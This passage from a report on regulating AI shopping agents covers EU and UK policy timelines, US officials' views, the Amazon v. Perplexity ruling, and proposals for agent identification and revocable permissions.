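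The European Parliament and the Council must still agree to the proposal, and its rules would apply twelve months after it entered into force. According to Legal 500's *Inside The EU’s Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it is not expected to be in force before the end of 2028. The UK Treasury's consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had published no response by mid-November.

US officials have shown little interest in new laws on agents. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for them, though he warned companies against using agents to avoid blame. In Amazon's case against Perplexity's shopping agent, a US appeals court held that, under a federal computer crime law, the user directing the agent was the one accessing Amazon's systems, according to William Fry. The court was reviewing a temporary order on a limited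 record, so the ruling does not settle who pays when an agent makes a bad purchase.

Shops can also set their own conditions. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves and to leave when asked, and it blocked Muse soon after launch, according to Bakolia's *ChatGPT Wallet Lets OpenAI's Dots AI Agents Shop On Your Behalf*. Identification would help investigators trace a payment, but it doesn't show that the agent is doing what its owner wants. Tang and Saadé therefore recommend records of what each agent may do, and permissions that can be withdrawn when its behaviour or the risk changes.
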